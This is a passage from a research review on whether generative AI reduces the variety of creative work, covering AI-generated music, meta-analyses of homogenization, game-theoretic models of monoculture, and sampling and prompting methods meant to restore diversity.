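Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, collected prompts, lyrics and tags for 101,953 songs that people published on Udio and its competitor Suno between May and October 2024. Tags are short descriptions of style, such as "acoustic pop". The journal version, *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioning in AI-Generated Music* (2026), gives the number of users as 60,342.

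The researchers used text embeddings to group 42,163 English lyrics by similarity. This produced 190 groups, on subjects including breakups, coffee and capybaras. The largest contained 854 worship songs, but 61 percent of the lyrics didn't fit into any group. Tags also varied, and 80.7 percent of the 35,746 different tags appeared only once.

These results show what people asked for, but they provide little evidence about convergence. The study had no comparison group of songs people made without AI, and it didn't analyze the recordings, so it couldn't detect whether songs about different subjects had almost the same backing track. The researchers also removed duplicate prompts before grouping them. This was reasonable for mapping subjects, but a study of convergence should keep identical prompts from different people and remove only repeats by the same person, since some users published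 several attempts at one song.

When a user names a real artist, Udio replaces the name with generic tags, which could make songs more alike. Casini and colleagues found 1,000 such replacements, covering 703 artists. In their examples, the tags for Drake and The Weeknd both include "male vocalist", "r&b" and "alternative r&b". The model may therefore receive overlapping descriptions from people who ask for different artists, though nobody seems to have tested whether the resulting songs sound more similar.

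### Regional genres that sound like pop

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) generated about 73,000 tracks with four commercial systems (Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion), using descriptions based on real artists from 79 countries. They then compared these recordings with the artists' own music.

One of their measures was the Fréchet audio distance, which compares the averages and the spread of two collections of audio embeddings. If each track had only one number, the distance would be:

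(difference between averages)² + (difference between standard deviations)²

For the six regional genres with the worst scores, the researchers also measured how far the generated tracks were from real pop and rock. In five of these genres, Mureka's tracks were closer to real pop and rock than to real music in the intended genre. Suno's opera and ghazal (a form of sung poetry) were closer to real pop than to real opera and ghazal.

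This is good evidence that some systems shift certain genres towards the mainstream, but the researchers chose the six worst cases, so the problem is probably smaller for most genres. Some of the descriptions may also have encouraged the shift. The published example, for a Turkish band, lists "pop/rock" alongside Turkish folk and Sufi music.

The distances don't show how varied the generated tracks were. Suppose real songs have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on some measure. A generated collection with an average of 11 and a standard deviation of 2 is at a distance of 1, and so is one with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Only the second collection is less varied than the real songs.

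Also, no musician chose, edited or performed these tracks. A ghazal singer who used Suno for ideas might reject anything that sounded like pop. One producer in Ronchini and colleagues' study complained that the model "fell short" on ethnic genres, which suggests that some users notice the problem.

### AI music on Spotify

*An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much fully generated music reaches listeners by matching Spotify's catalog with labels from Deezer, a streaming service that detects AI-generated tracks. AI tracks made up less than 1 percent of new weekly releases in January 2024 but over 40 percent by early November 2025.

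Few people listen to the AI tracks. From January to May 2026, 92.7 percent of them had fewer than 1,000 plays, compared with 67.5 percent of the human-made tracks. The researchers estimated from plays that AI music earned about 0.3 percent of royalties.

Any measured effect on variety would therefore depend on whether researchers counted releases or plays. If 40 percent of new releases are AI-generated, 16 percent of random pairs would consist of two AI-generated tracks. If researchers instead chose tracks in proportion to royalties, only about one pair in 110,000 would. The catalog could become much more uniform while what people hear hardly changes.

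The researchers found that nearly 40 percent of the recommendations Spotify made from AI tracks were for other AI tracks, and they suggest that AI tracks often share characteristics. This is only weak evidence of similarity, because Spotify also bases its recommendations on listening habits. The study didn't measure how similar the tracks sound, because the researchers avoided downloading audio for copyright reasons.

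The most wide-ranging 1 percent of AI musicians each released music in more than 12 genres. Each musician's output is varied, but they could all be releasing similar music in the same genres. A few very productive artists could also distort measurements of similarity. By October 2025, most new AI tracks came from artists who released at least 30 a month. Researchers should sample one track per artist, or they would partly be measuring how much these artists repeat themselves.

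The Deezer labels don't reliably identify songs written with AI assistance. Deezer designed its detector to find fully generated tracks, so if a band wrote a song with Udio's help and then recorded it themselves, the song would probably be labeled human-made. If assisted songs are converging, some of that convergence would appear in the human comparison group.

Spotify has introduced a policy for labeling AI-generated music, according to Duke Today's *What Happens to Human Creativity in the Age of AI* (2026). A team at Duke University is collecting data on whether artists' popularity changes after they receive an AI label. These labels would be more useful for studying convergence if they separated fully generated music from AI-assisted music.

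### Music was changing before AI

Hamilton and Pearce (2024), in *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts*, analyzed the main melodies of the top five US hits of each year since 1950. They found that melodies became less complex, with major breaks around 1975 and 2000:

| Period | Average step between notes, in semitones | Notes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1974 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
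| 1975–1999 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2000–2022 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Pitches and rhythms also became more predictable. But these averages describe individual melodies, and simple melodies can still differ from each other. The trend towards more notes is also the opposite of the Carnegie Mellon result, in which AI-assisted melodies had fewer notes.

Some evidence suggests that pieces also became more alike. In *Decoding the evolution of melodic and harmonic structure of Western music*, Di Marco, Loru and colleagues (2026) studied about 20,000 pieces from nearly four centuries. They represented each piece as a network in which the notes are points and the moves between notes are links. The networks became simpler and more similar over time, and classical music and jazz increasingly resembled newer genres. *On computational approaches to Pop music culture* (2026) describes an analysis of 464,411 songs that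 found that pitch progressions became less varied between 1955 and 2010.

Harmony and timbre show a different pattern. Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of popular music*, examined both in about 17,000 recordings from the US charts and found that diversity fell to a low around 1986 and then recovered. Hamilton guesses that melodies became simpler to compensate for growing complexity elsewhere, according to Queen Mary University of London's *pop melodies getting simpler in the age of complexity*. *The evolution of inharmonicity and noisiness in contemporary popular music* (2024) suggests that researchers limit their conclusions to the features they measure, which seems sensible given how much these results conflict.

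As with websites, earlier trends make simple before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Suppose the similarity between hit melodies had been rising by 0.002 per year before Suno and Udio became popular in 2024, and kept rising at that rate. Hits from 2024–2026 would be about 0.006 more alike than those from 2021–2023 even if AI had no effect. Researchers could subtract the earlier trend, but a sudden change in 2024 still wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, since melodies also changed suddenly around 1975 and 2000.

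### An experiment that could measure convergence

The evidence is far weaker for music than for writing. Several randomized experiments have directly compared texts by different people with and without AI, and the staggered release on Change.org provides evidence from published writing. Music doesn't yet have a published equivalent of either.

The quickest way to make progress would be to compare the melodies the Carnegie Mellon team already has. If the team split its 140 participants equally and the melodies' average similarities had a standard deviation of 0.03, a difference between the groups would need to be about 0.02 to be statistically significant. With 200 people in each group, a difference of about 0.012 would be enough.

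A larger experiment could randomly assign composers to work alone, with a library of human-made recordings, or with an AI system. Comparing the AI and library groups would help show whether any convergence came from AI or just from hearing finished music. Everyone should have the same briefs, time limit, instruments and number of bars, and the AI group should have to generate at least one track. The researchers should save both the notes and the audio so they can compare melody, rhythm, harmony and timbre separately.

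Researchers could then compare works within each brief and use a permutation test. Comparing the assisted music with fully generated tracks from the same briefs would show how close it had come to the AI's own output. Listeners who don't know which pieces involved AI could also judge which ones sound alike, to check whether the measured differences are audible.

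## Weighing individual gains against lost variety

### Two pooled estimates

De Rooij and Biskjaer conducted a meta-analysis, converting 61 results from 19 studies to a common scale and averaging them. The studies compared people creating with AI and people creating alone. The conference version of the review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of *d* = 0.334, so work made with AI was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation.

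If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the chance that a random AI-assisted score shows more similarity than a random unassisted one is:

Φ(*d* / √2) = Φ(0.236), or about 59 percent

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The chance would be 50 percent if AI had no effect.

The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transportation, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. PsyPost reports that a small group of field studies also showed a significant effect, and that the review had too little evidence on music to cover it properly.

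An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger effect. It covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants, but only four of those studies, with 1,017 participants, measured variety.

| | De Rooij and Biskjaer | Holzner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| End of search | Early 2026 | May 2025 |
| Studies of variety | 19 | 4 |
| Results | 61 | 6 |
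| Average loss of variety, in standard deviations | 0.334 | 0.863 |
| Chance that a random AI-assisted score shows more similarity | 59% | 73% |

With so few results, one unusual study can change the average a lot. Removing one outlier reduced Holzner and colleagues' estimate from 0.863 to 0.656. One of their four studies also seems to have compared stories by 59 people with stories by 60 language models. The models' stories would be AI-only output, which is usually much more repetitive than work that people have shaped.

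How a study calculates the standard deviation could also matter. In an earlier example, the standard deviation was 0.10 across the similarities of pairs and 0.03 across the works' average similarities. A rise of 0.013 would be 0.13 standard deviations on the first scale and 0.43 on the second, so the same data could count as a tiny effect or a moderate one.

De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate of the average effect is more reliable because it draws on far more studies. But the effect probably varies a lot between settings. Holzner and colleagues estimated that true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.56, though six results are too few for a precise estimate.

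Holzner and colleagues also pooled 21 results on the creativity of individuals' work. AI raised creativity by 0.273 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.018 to 0.528). The gain was 0.743 for product ideas but only 0.048 for creative writing, where the interval was wide enough to include a moderate gain or loss. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Doshi, Hauser and their coauthors report that AI improved individual work but reduced variety in several settings, including contests to write funny captions.

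The gain of 0.273 standard deviations in creativity and the rise of 0.334 standard deviations in similarity have no common scale of value, so the larger number does not show that the loss outweighs the gain. Weighing one against the other requires some idea of what variety is worth and who loses when it falls.

### The social dilemma

In the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*, Hauser says the situation resembles a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off. Writers who get better ratings with AI have a reason to keep using it, even if everyone's stories become more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* describes variety as a public good, because each distinctive work adds to a pool that other people can draw on.

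Suppose there are 100 creators. Each creator who adopts AI gains 1, but the resulting loss of variety reduces the group's total benefit by 3, shared equally. Every creator, including the adopter, therefore loses 0.03 for each adoption.

| Number of adopters | Result for each adopter | Result for each non-adopter | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.03 | −2 |
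| 50 | −0.50 | −1.50 | −100 |
| 100 | −2.00 | – | −200 |

A creator is 0.97 better off adopting AI than not, whatever the others do. Yet if everyone adopts it, everyone ends up at −2. A creator who refuses on principle while the others adopt does even worse, at about −3, and leaves each of them only 0.03 better off.

The conclusion depends on each adopter causing the group a total loss of 3. If that loss were 0.5, universal adoption would leave everyone at +0.5, and there would be no dilemma.

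Researchers have measured changes in similarity and parts of the gain, including ratings and time saved. But nobody seems to have measured the value of the lost variety in the same units as the gain. It is also unclear who bears the loss. If it falls mainly on readers, creators could all be better off with AI and would have no reason to agree among themselves to use it less.

### How variety changes with the adoption rate

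The calculation assumes that every adopter reduces variety by the same amount. Nguyen and colleagues show why this is unlikely. The average distance between works, like average similarity, depends on how many pairs contain two assisted works, one or none.

As adoption rises, average quality and effort change linearly, but variety falls at an increasing rate. Suppose the average distance is 1.00 between two unassisted works, 0.95 between an unassisted and an assisted work, and 0.80 between two assisted works. Variety, measured as the average distance across all pairs, falls from 1.00 to 0.925 when half the population adopts AI, then to 0.80 when everyone does. The second half of the population reduces variety more than the first because a growing share of pairs consists of two assisted works.

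As more people use AI, variety can rise at first if assisted works are far enough from unassisted ones. For example, if the average distance is 1.00 between two unassisted works, 1.05 between an assisted and an unassisted work, and 0.80 between two assisted works, the average across all pairs peaks at about 1.01 when a sixth of people use AI, then falls to 0.80 when everyone does.

Nguyen and colleagues collected about 2,200 scientific hypotheses and 2,200 very short stories to estimate these curves. One set came from people alone, two from AI alone, and eight from people and AI working together in different ways. When everyone used the same model, either to write a draft they edited or to finish a draft they started, quality rose with adoption and variety generally fell. Several curves peaked at partial adoption when the assistant drew on a mixture of models and personas.

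The researchers simulated adoption by mixing works from people assigned to use AI with works from people who weren't. In real life, people choose whether to use AI, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment on hypotheses, in which 50 people in each group could accept or refuse one kind of help. The table compares the results with simulations at the same adoption rate. A value of 1 is the level for people without AI.

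| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Variety, free choice | Variety, simulated | Quality, free choice | Quality, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Ideas to write up | 67% | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The simulations predicted variety well but overestimated quality each time. People who accept AI help may differ from those who refuse it, and having a choice may change how people work. Experiments that require everyone in a group to use AI could therefore overstate the individual gain.

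Two-thirds of the people offered ideas from AI accepted them. The whole group's work was slightly more varied than work done without AI, but its quality was slightly lower. The group also took 12 percent less time, so some people may adopt AI for convenience even if their work doesn't improve.

Nguyen and colleagues could also predict the curve for a new assistant from data on other assistants. Their typical error fell by about half when they added information about how varied the AI's own answers were, how different they were from people's answers, and how strongly the AI influenced the finished work. But these curves leave out other possible effects of adoption, such as non-users imitating AI users or avoiding popular ideas because too many people are selling them.

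### When a better shared tool makes everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models a similar problem in hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

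If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the second name on a list that may be wrong. With its own evaluator, it would get an independent opinion and might find a good candidate the first firm missed.

A small example shows how this can create a dilemma. Suppose there are three candidates and only the best is worth hiring. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely, by a factor of 0.50 for the firms' own evaluators and 0.45 for the algorithm. Each firm's chance of hiring the best candidate is then:

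| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 its own evaluator | 46.5% | 43.0% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, both do slightly worse than if both had used their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which a better algorithm has this effect.

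The loss in the example is tiny, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on how large such a loss can get. In a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible total. This assumes that no firm could do better by switching advice, and that the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly.

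The proof compares the actual outcome with the best possible one. Either firms choosing earlier have hired people worth at least half of the best total, or people worth more than half are still available when the right firm's turn comes. In the second case, firms could get about that much by switching advice, so if none wants to switch, they must already be getting at least that much.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this result reassuring, but a guarantee that at least half the value will survive is not very comforting on its own. If the advice is biased enough, there is no limit on the loss. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve greatly when firms respond strategically to the ranking instead of following it. Similarly, a writer could reject a chatbot's first idea on the assumption that other people have already received it.

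Hiring is only a rough model of creative work. In these models, firms all agree on what makes a good candidate, whereas readers have different tastes. The models also include only the value to firms, but much of the concern about creative variety is about everyone else.

### When competition rewards being different

Creators who compete for the same audience have a reason to avoid making similar work. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, compares this to Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. If the category is fish and the letter is S, "snapper" may be a better answer than "salmon" because fewer people will think of it.

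In Raghavan's model, people use the same AI tool to produce one of several types of work, and those who produce the same type compete for its audience. Users can make the tool's less likely outputs more common, but they can't change which outputs it ranks highest.

Suppose two writers each choose between a thriller, with an audience worth 3, and a western, with an audience worth 2, and split the audience equally if they choose the same one. If both always write thrillers, each gets 1.5. If one writer chooses a thriller with probability *p*, the other can expect 3 − 1.5*p* from a thriller and 1 + *p* from a western. The two payoffs are equal when *p* is 4/5, so if both writers choose thrillers with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy.

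| Chance that each writer chooses a thriller | Chance that both choose the same | Expected value for each writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no allowance for competition) | 100% | 1.5 |
| 4/5 (each does what is best for themselves) | 68% | 1.8 |
| 3/5 (best for both together) | 52% | 1.9 |

In this example, competition recovers three-quarters of the value that the writers would lose by always choosing the same type. It doesn't recover the rest because a writer who chooses a thriller has no reason to consider the audience this takes from the other writer.

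Raghavan proves that variety increases, or at least doesn't fall, when there are more competitors or a bigger penalty for being similar. Variety is still generally below the social optimum, except when a duplicate is worth nothing, as in Scattergories. In that case, the writers in the example would choose thrillers with probability 3/5, which is also the social optimum.

The social dilemma is weaker in markets where similar works compete, because adopters bear more of the damage themselves. In the example with 100 creators, an adopter bore only 0.03 of the damage, but a novelist whose book is nearly the same as a rival's could lose half the audience.

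But many people who use AI don't face this kind of competition. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. Similar problems do no harm until some teachers publish their solutions online, where students at other schools can copy them. Someone writing a wedding speech or an email to their boss rarely loses anything because a stranger wrote something similar.

To test the idea with people, Jo and Raghavan offered some participants an incentive to be original. The evidence that the incentive increased variety was strongest among people using AI. The incentive also seems to have mattered more for the tightly constrained camera pitches than for stories, perhaps because the story task already left people plenty of room to differ. Even so, AI-assisted work was significantly more alike than unassisted work in 19 of 28 embedding tests.

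### Who gives up their own style

People also have private reasons to accept work that doesn't quite suit them. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who can accept an AI's default output, spend effort explaining what they want, or do the task alone.

Suppose an AI writes sentences averaging 18 words. A writer who prefers 17 will probably accept them. One who prefers 13 might ask for shorter sentences and settle for 15. One who prefers 6 may find it easier to write without AI. The writer who prefers 13 ends up furthest from their own style. In Castro and colleagues' model, too, the people who lose the most of their own voice are those whose preferences fall between the most common and the most unusual.

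When everyone uses AI, people's outputs vary less than their preferences do. The effect should be stronger where working without AI is difficult, as in making images, or where speed matters most.

The loss of variety can worsen with each new model if companies train models on people's AI-assisted work. Each model has less variety to learn from, so unusual requests become harder to explain and more people settle for something conventional. Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral". If everyone has to use the AI and people's preferences can only be so unusual, the outputs eventually become identical.

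In simulations where people could choose to work without AI, variety fell and recovered in cycles. As the AI became more conventional, people with the most unusual preferences stopped using it, and their work made the next model's training data more varied. Average effects from experiments that assign people to use AI leave out this kind of response because participants can't stop using the AI.

These results come from mathematics and simulations, so they show what could happen rather than how likely it is. In the model, all users know what they want and how much effort it would take to ask for it. Real users may not realize that they have moved away from their own style, and Baumler and colleagues' participants apparently didn't.

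### When lost variety could be harmless

A rise in similarity doesn't show that anything valuable has disappeared. If AI mainly replaces confusing or dull stories with competent ones, most readers may prefer the collection even if it is less varied. Doshi and Hauser's results offer some support for this. According to the University of Exeter, raters found that stories by less creative writers were up to 26.6 percent better written when the writers used AI.

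Whether this is a good trade depends on how people use the collection. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. AI raises the average by 0.27, close to Holzner and colleagues' estimate, but also reduces the standard deviation to 0.8. For 100 stories, the expected results are:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worst story | −2.51 | −1.74 |
| Average story | 0 | 0.27 |
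| Best story | 2.51 | 2.28 |

Someone who reads a random story is better off with AI, but a publisher who prints only the best of the 100 stories is worse off. With this gain in average quality, the publisher loses whenever AI reduces the spread of quality by more than about 11 percent.

Convergence studies usually measure only how similar works are, and variation in content or style is different from variation in quality. To find out whether AI removes mostly bad works, researchers could ask people to rate the works least like the rest of their group, both for groups that used AI and for groups that didn't. If the unusual works made without AI were mostly bad, losing them would matter less.

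Similarity itself is sometimes useful. Raghavan notes that in some markets producers benefit when their choices match. An unfamiliar website is easier to use if its menu is where people expect it, and fire-safety instructions don't need a distinctive style.

AI could also increase total variety by helping more people create. Suppose 100 people write stories with 60 different plots. If AI brings in another 200 people, and all 300 produce 90 different plots, there are fewer plots per writer, but readers have 30 more to choose from. Zhou and colleagues found something similar on an art website, where people who adopted AI contributed more new subjects mainly because they made more pictures.

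This argument is plausible because AI seems to help beginners most. Holzner and colleagues estimated a gain in creativity of 0.654 standard deviations for laypeople, compared with almost none for people from academia or business. But the participants had already agreed to join an experiment, so the result doesn't show that AI brings new people into writing or art. New works also add little variety in practice if nobody sees or hears them, as with most AI-generated music on Spotify.

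De Rooij and Biskjaer say their findings show a "reorganization" of creative diversity rather than a loss of creativity. That is reasonable for individual creativity, which can improve while works become more alike. But if variety has moved elsewhere, researchers should be able to find where it has increased, and an average rise in similarity can't show that. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (Ghafouri, 2025) also argues that homogenization is only the first stage of a more complex process, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure that process.

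### After people stop using AI

The most direct evidence suggests that the loss of variety may persist after people stop using AI, which would make it matter more. *When ChatGPT is gone*, the small study of 61 students, analyzed 3,302 ideas and 427 longer solutions and found that the ChatGPT users' work grew more alike over five days of use. After they stopped using it, the similarity outlasted the gain in creativity.

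If this result is right, withdrawing AI could be worse than leaving it in place. In the example with 100 creators, universal adoption left everyone at −2. If they then lost AI and its gain of 1, but their work stayed just as similar, everyone would be at −3.

However, 61 people is a small sample for measuring similarity, however many ideas each of them wrote. The students may also have remembered suggestions from earlier sessions and reused them, a much narrower effect than a lasting change in how they think. Giving people a new kind of task after they stop using AI would help distinguish between these explanations.

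De Rooij and Biskjaer's review found that the similarity carried over when people were given new tasks after using AI, though PsyPost notes that only a small group of studies tested this. A larger experiment could follow several hundred people for months to test whether, and how quickly, their work becomes more varied again. That would show whether regular breaks from AI are enough to protect variety.

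## Testing whether changes to the model restore variety

Companies and users can try to make an assistant's suggestions more varied by adjusting its settings, rewriting its instructions or training it differently. Most tests of these changes have used output the AI produced alone, so they show whether the suggestions become more varied but not whether people's finished work does.

### Why assistants repeat themselves

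In the later stages of post-training, developers usually collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this reduces variety because people prefer text that sounds familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, raters tended to rate the answer that was more probable under a base model as more helpful.

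Zhang and colleagues treat a rating as the answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training aims for high ratings, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The best solution is then:

probability after training ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels out and only the first term matters. Any typicality bias makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect on these answers as a temperature of 1/γ. Suppose a base model would choose between three equally good plots with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent:

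| γ | Plot A | Plot B | Plot C | Chance that two users get the same plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | Under 1% | 94% |

Typicality bias probably explains only part of the loss. Zhang and colleagues generated poems with versions of the open model Tulu 3 from different stages of training, and scored variety as 100 percent minus the average cosine similarity. The base model scored 45.4 percent. The score fell to 20.8 percent after training on example answers and to 10.8 percent after training on preferences. The first drop was larger, and raters' preferences can't directly explain it because that stage doesn't use ratings. But training on examples doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can leave a model's output less or more varied than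 the target, depending on the model and the data.

Post-training also seems to make different models' answers more alike. Qiu and colleagues followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, through the same training stages. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after training on examples to 0.172 after training on preferences.

All of this evidence comes from AI-only output, but it fits Padmakumar and He's finding that InstructGPT made people's finished essays more alike while GPT-3 had no clear effect.

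### Repetition within and across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen gave identical mottos for a social media page about success.

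If these results are right, people can't protect variety just by choosing different companies' assistants. But part of each score comes from the shared request, and the study had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them. They point out that time as a river is one of the oldest human metaphors, so people might repeat it often too.

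Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. It asked each model for unusual uses of ordinary objects and measured the embedding distance between answers from different companies' models. The average distance fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest, but on Jiang and colleagues' requests it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

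The larger fall could be partly due to length, because Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text and newer models may write longer lists. They suggest controlling for length in future work.

Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models from 2024 to 2026. Embedding distance between models also fell, by 10 percent, but distance based on matching individual sentences rose by 9.6 percent. The gap between models changed significantly on 21 measures and widened on 14 of them. Each model also repeated itself more on most measures. A population that shares one assistant may therefore get increasingly repetitive text, while one that uses several may at least get different wording. Both studies used text written by AI alone.

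### Temperature and other sampling settings

Steerability is how far instructions, examples or settings can move a model away from its default output. Temperature is the simplest setting to change. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a temperature of γ would undo the sharpening among equally good answers. But it would also weaken the term that favors good answers over bad ones, which may be one reason high temperatures produce gibberish. Real temperature settings act on one word at a time, so the formula only approximates their effect.

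A modest increase in temperature can still help. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) generated story plots at a temperature of 0.7, and several were redundant. Raising the temperature to 0.9 solved the problem.

Min-p sampling is meant to allow high temperatures without producing gibberish. It discards any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. Jiang and colleagues used it with a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Extreme repetition fell, but 61.2 percent of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

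Jiang and colleagues concluded that relying on settings alone would burden users too much, and that companies should also change how they train models. Min-p's creators tested their sampling method with human raters, but a reanalysis of those ratings found that it didn't improve variety over ordinary sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p's failure is little evidence about other remedies.

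XTC, a newer method, removes the most likely words when there are several plausible choices. *XTC* (2026) reports that in a blind comparison of 100 pairs of AI-only texts, people found XTC's writing more stylistically diverse, with no loss of quality. Each pair contained one ordinary text and one XTC text, so the comparison doesn't show whether different users would get different texts. Suppose the next word has an 80 percent chance of being "ship" and a 20 percent chance of being "raft". If XTC always removes "ship", the sentence is less predictable, but any two users will both get "raft". Without XTC, they would have a 68 percent chance of getting the same word.

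### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers and an estimated probability for each. Zhang and colleagues suggest requesting five answers at a time, and optionally only ones with probabilities below 0.10. They say this works because the most typical answer to "tell me a joke" is one very typical joke, while the most typical answer to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes.

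Three stories written from an ordinary request to begin with "Without a goodbye" were all about a woman named Elara who vanishes and leaves behind a man named Liam. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend who announces a move to Patagonia by email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses during a dance.

Here is an invented example for ideas about the sea. A program asks for five ideas with probabilities, then uses the probabilities to draw one for the user:

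| Idea | Chance with an ordinary request | Chance with verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A storm | 90% | 40% |
| Buried treasure | 10% | 25% |
| A mutiny | 0% | 15% |
| A ghost ship | 0% | 12% |
| A singing whale | 0% | 8% |

The chance that two users get the same idea falls from 82 percent to 27 percent. But suppose the program shows everyone all five ideas. If half the users pick the ghost ship because they like it best, and the rest draw at random as before, the chance rises to 38 percent. If everyone picks the ghost ship, it is 100 percent. Users would see more variety but could write stories that are more alike than with an ordinary request. There is some reason to worry about this, since access to five AI ideas instead of one did little to make writers' stories more varied in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

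In AI-only poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised Zhang and colleagues' embedding-based measure of variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. They also asked people to rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Answers with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

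For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities seems to have mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), which also tested AI-only output, found that verbalized sampling did no better overall than asking for all the answers. But its questions had many correct answers, so the result is weaker evidence about creative writing.

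Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling also reduced quality, though less in larger models. In *Creative Priming* (2026), an automated judge gave GPT-5.4's ordinary answers 89.7 and its verbalized-sampling answers 85.2. The paper's best combined scores for quality and variety came from adding a different creative hint, written by a second model, to verbalized sampling for each batch of answers. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) found that, without an instruction about length, verbalized sampling produced "stories" of a single sentence.

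### Rewording the request and adding personas

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, using 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the AI-only answers more varied on embedding measures, and the poet version had the largest effect. Among answers the researchers could classify by main idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent with the most effective rewordings.

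It is less clear that the answers contained more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet instruction, but the increase was not statistically significant. The share of answers the researchers couldn't classify roughly doubled, and they didn't measure the answers' quality. Some of the added variety may therefore have been in wording, or in metaphors that were hard to understand.

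Giving different users different instructions should make their writing more varied than giving everyone the same poet persona, which still leaves them all with the same assistant. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) compared fiction written by AI alone from a basic prompt with fiction written from detailed prompts, each containing an invented author's biography. Average similarity was 0.682 with the basic prompt and 0.580 with the biographies. It was 0.71 among texts that shared a biography, so most of the benefit depended on using different biographies.

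The details in a persona probably matter too. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes a game in which players sometimes had to give different answers from each other. The researchers gave AI players personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. The AI players still did significantly worse than people at choosing different answers. A persona with a sense of humor and favorite subjects may change a story more than one that lists only an age and a job.

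### Examples of the user's own style

A user can also paste in their earlier writing and ask the assistant to match it. Each user's samples are different, so this could make their texts differ from other users' without anyone inventing personas. It could also preserve the features that AI editing tends to remove, such as a writer's usual sentence length.

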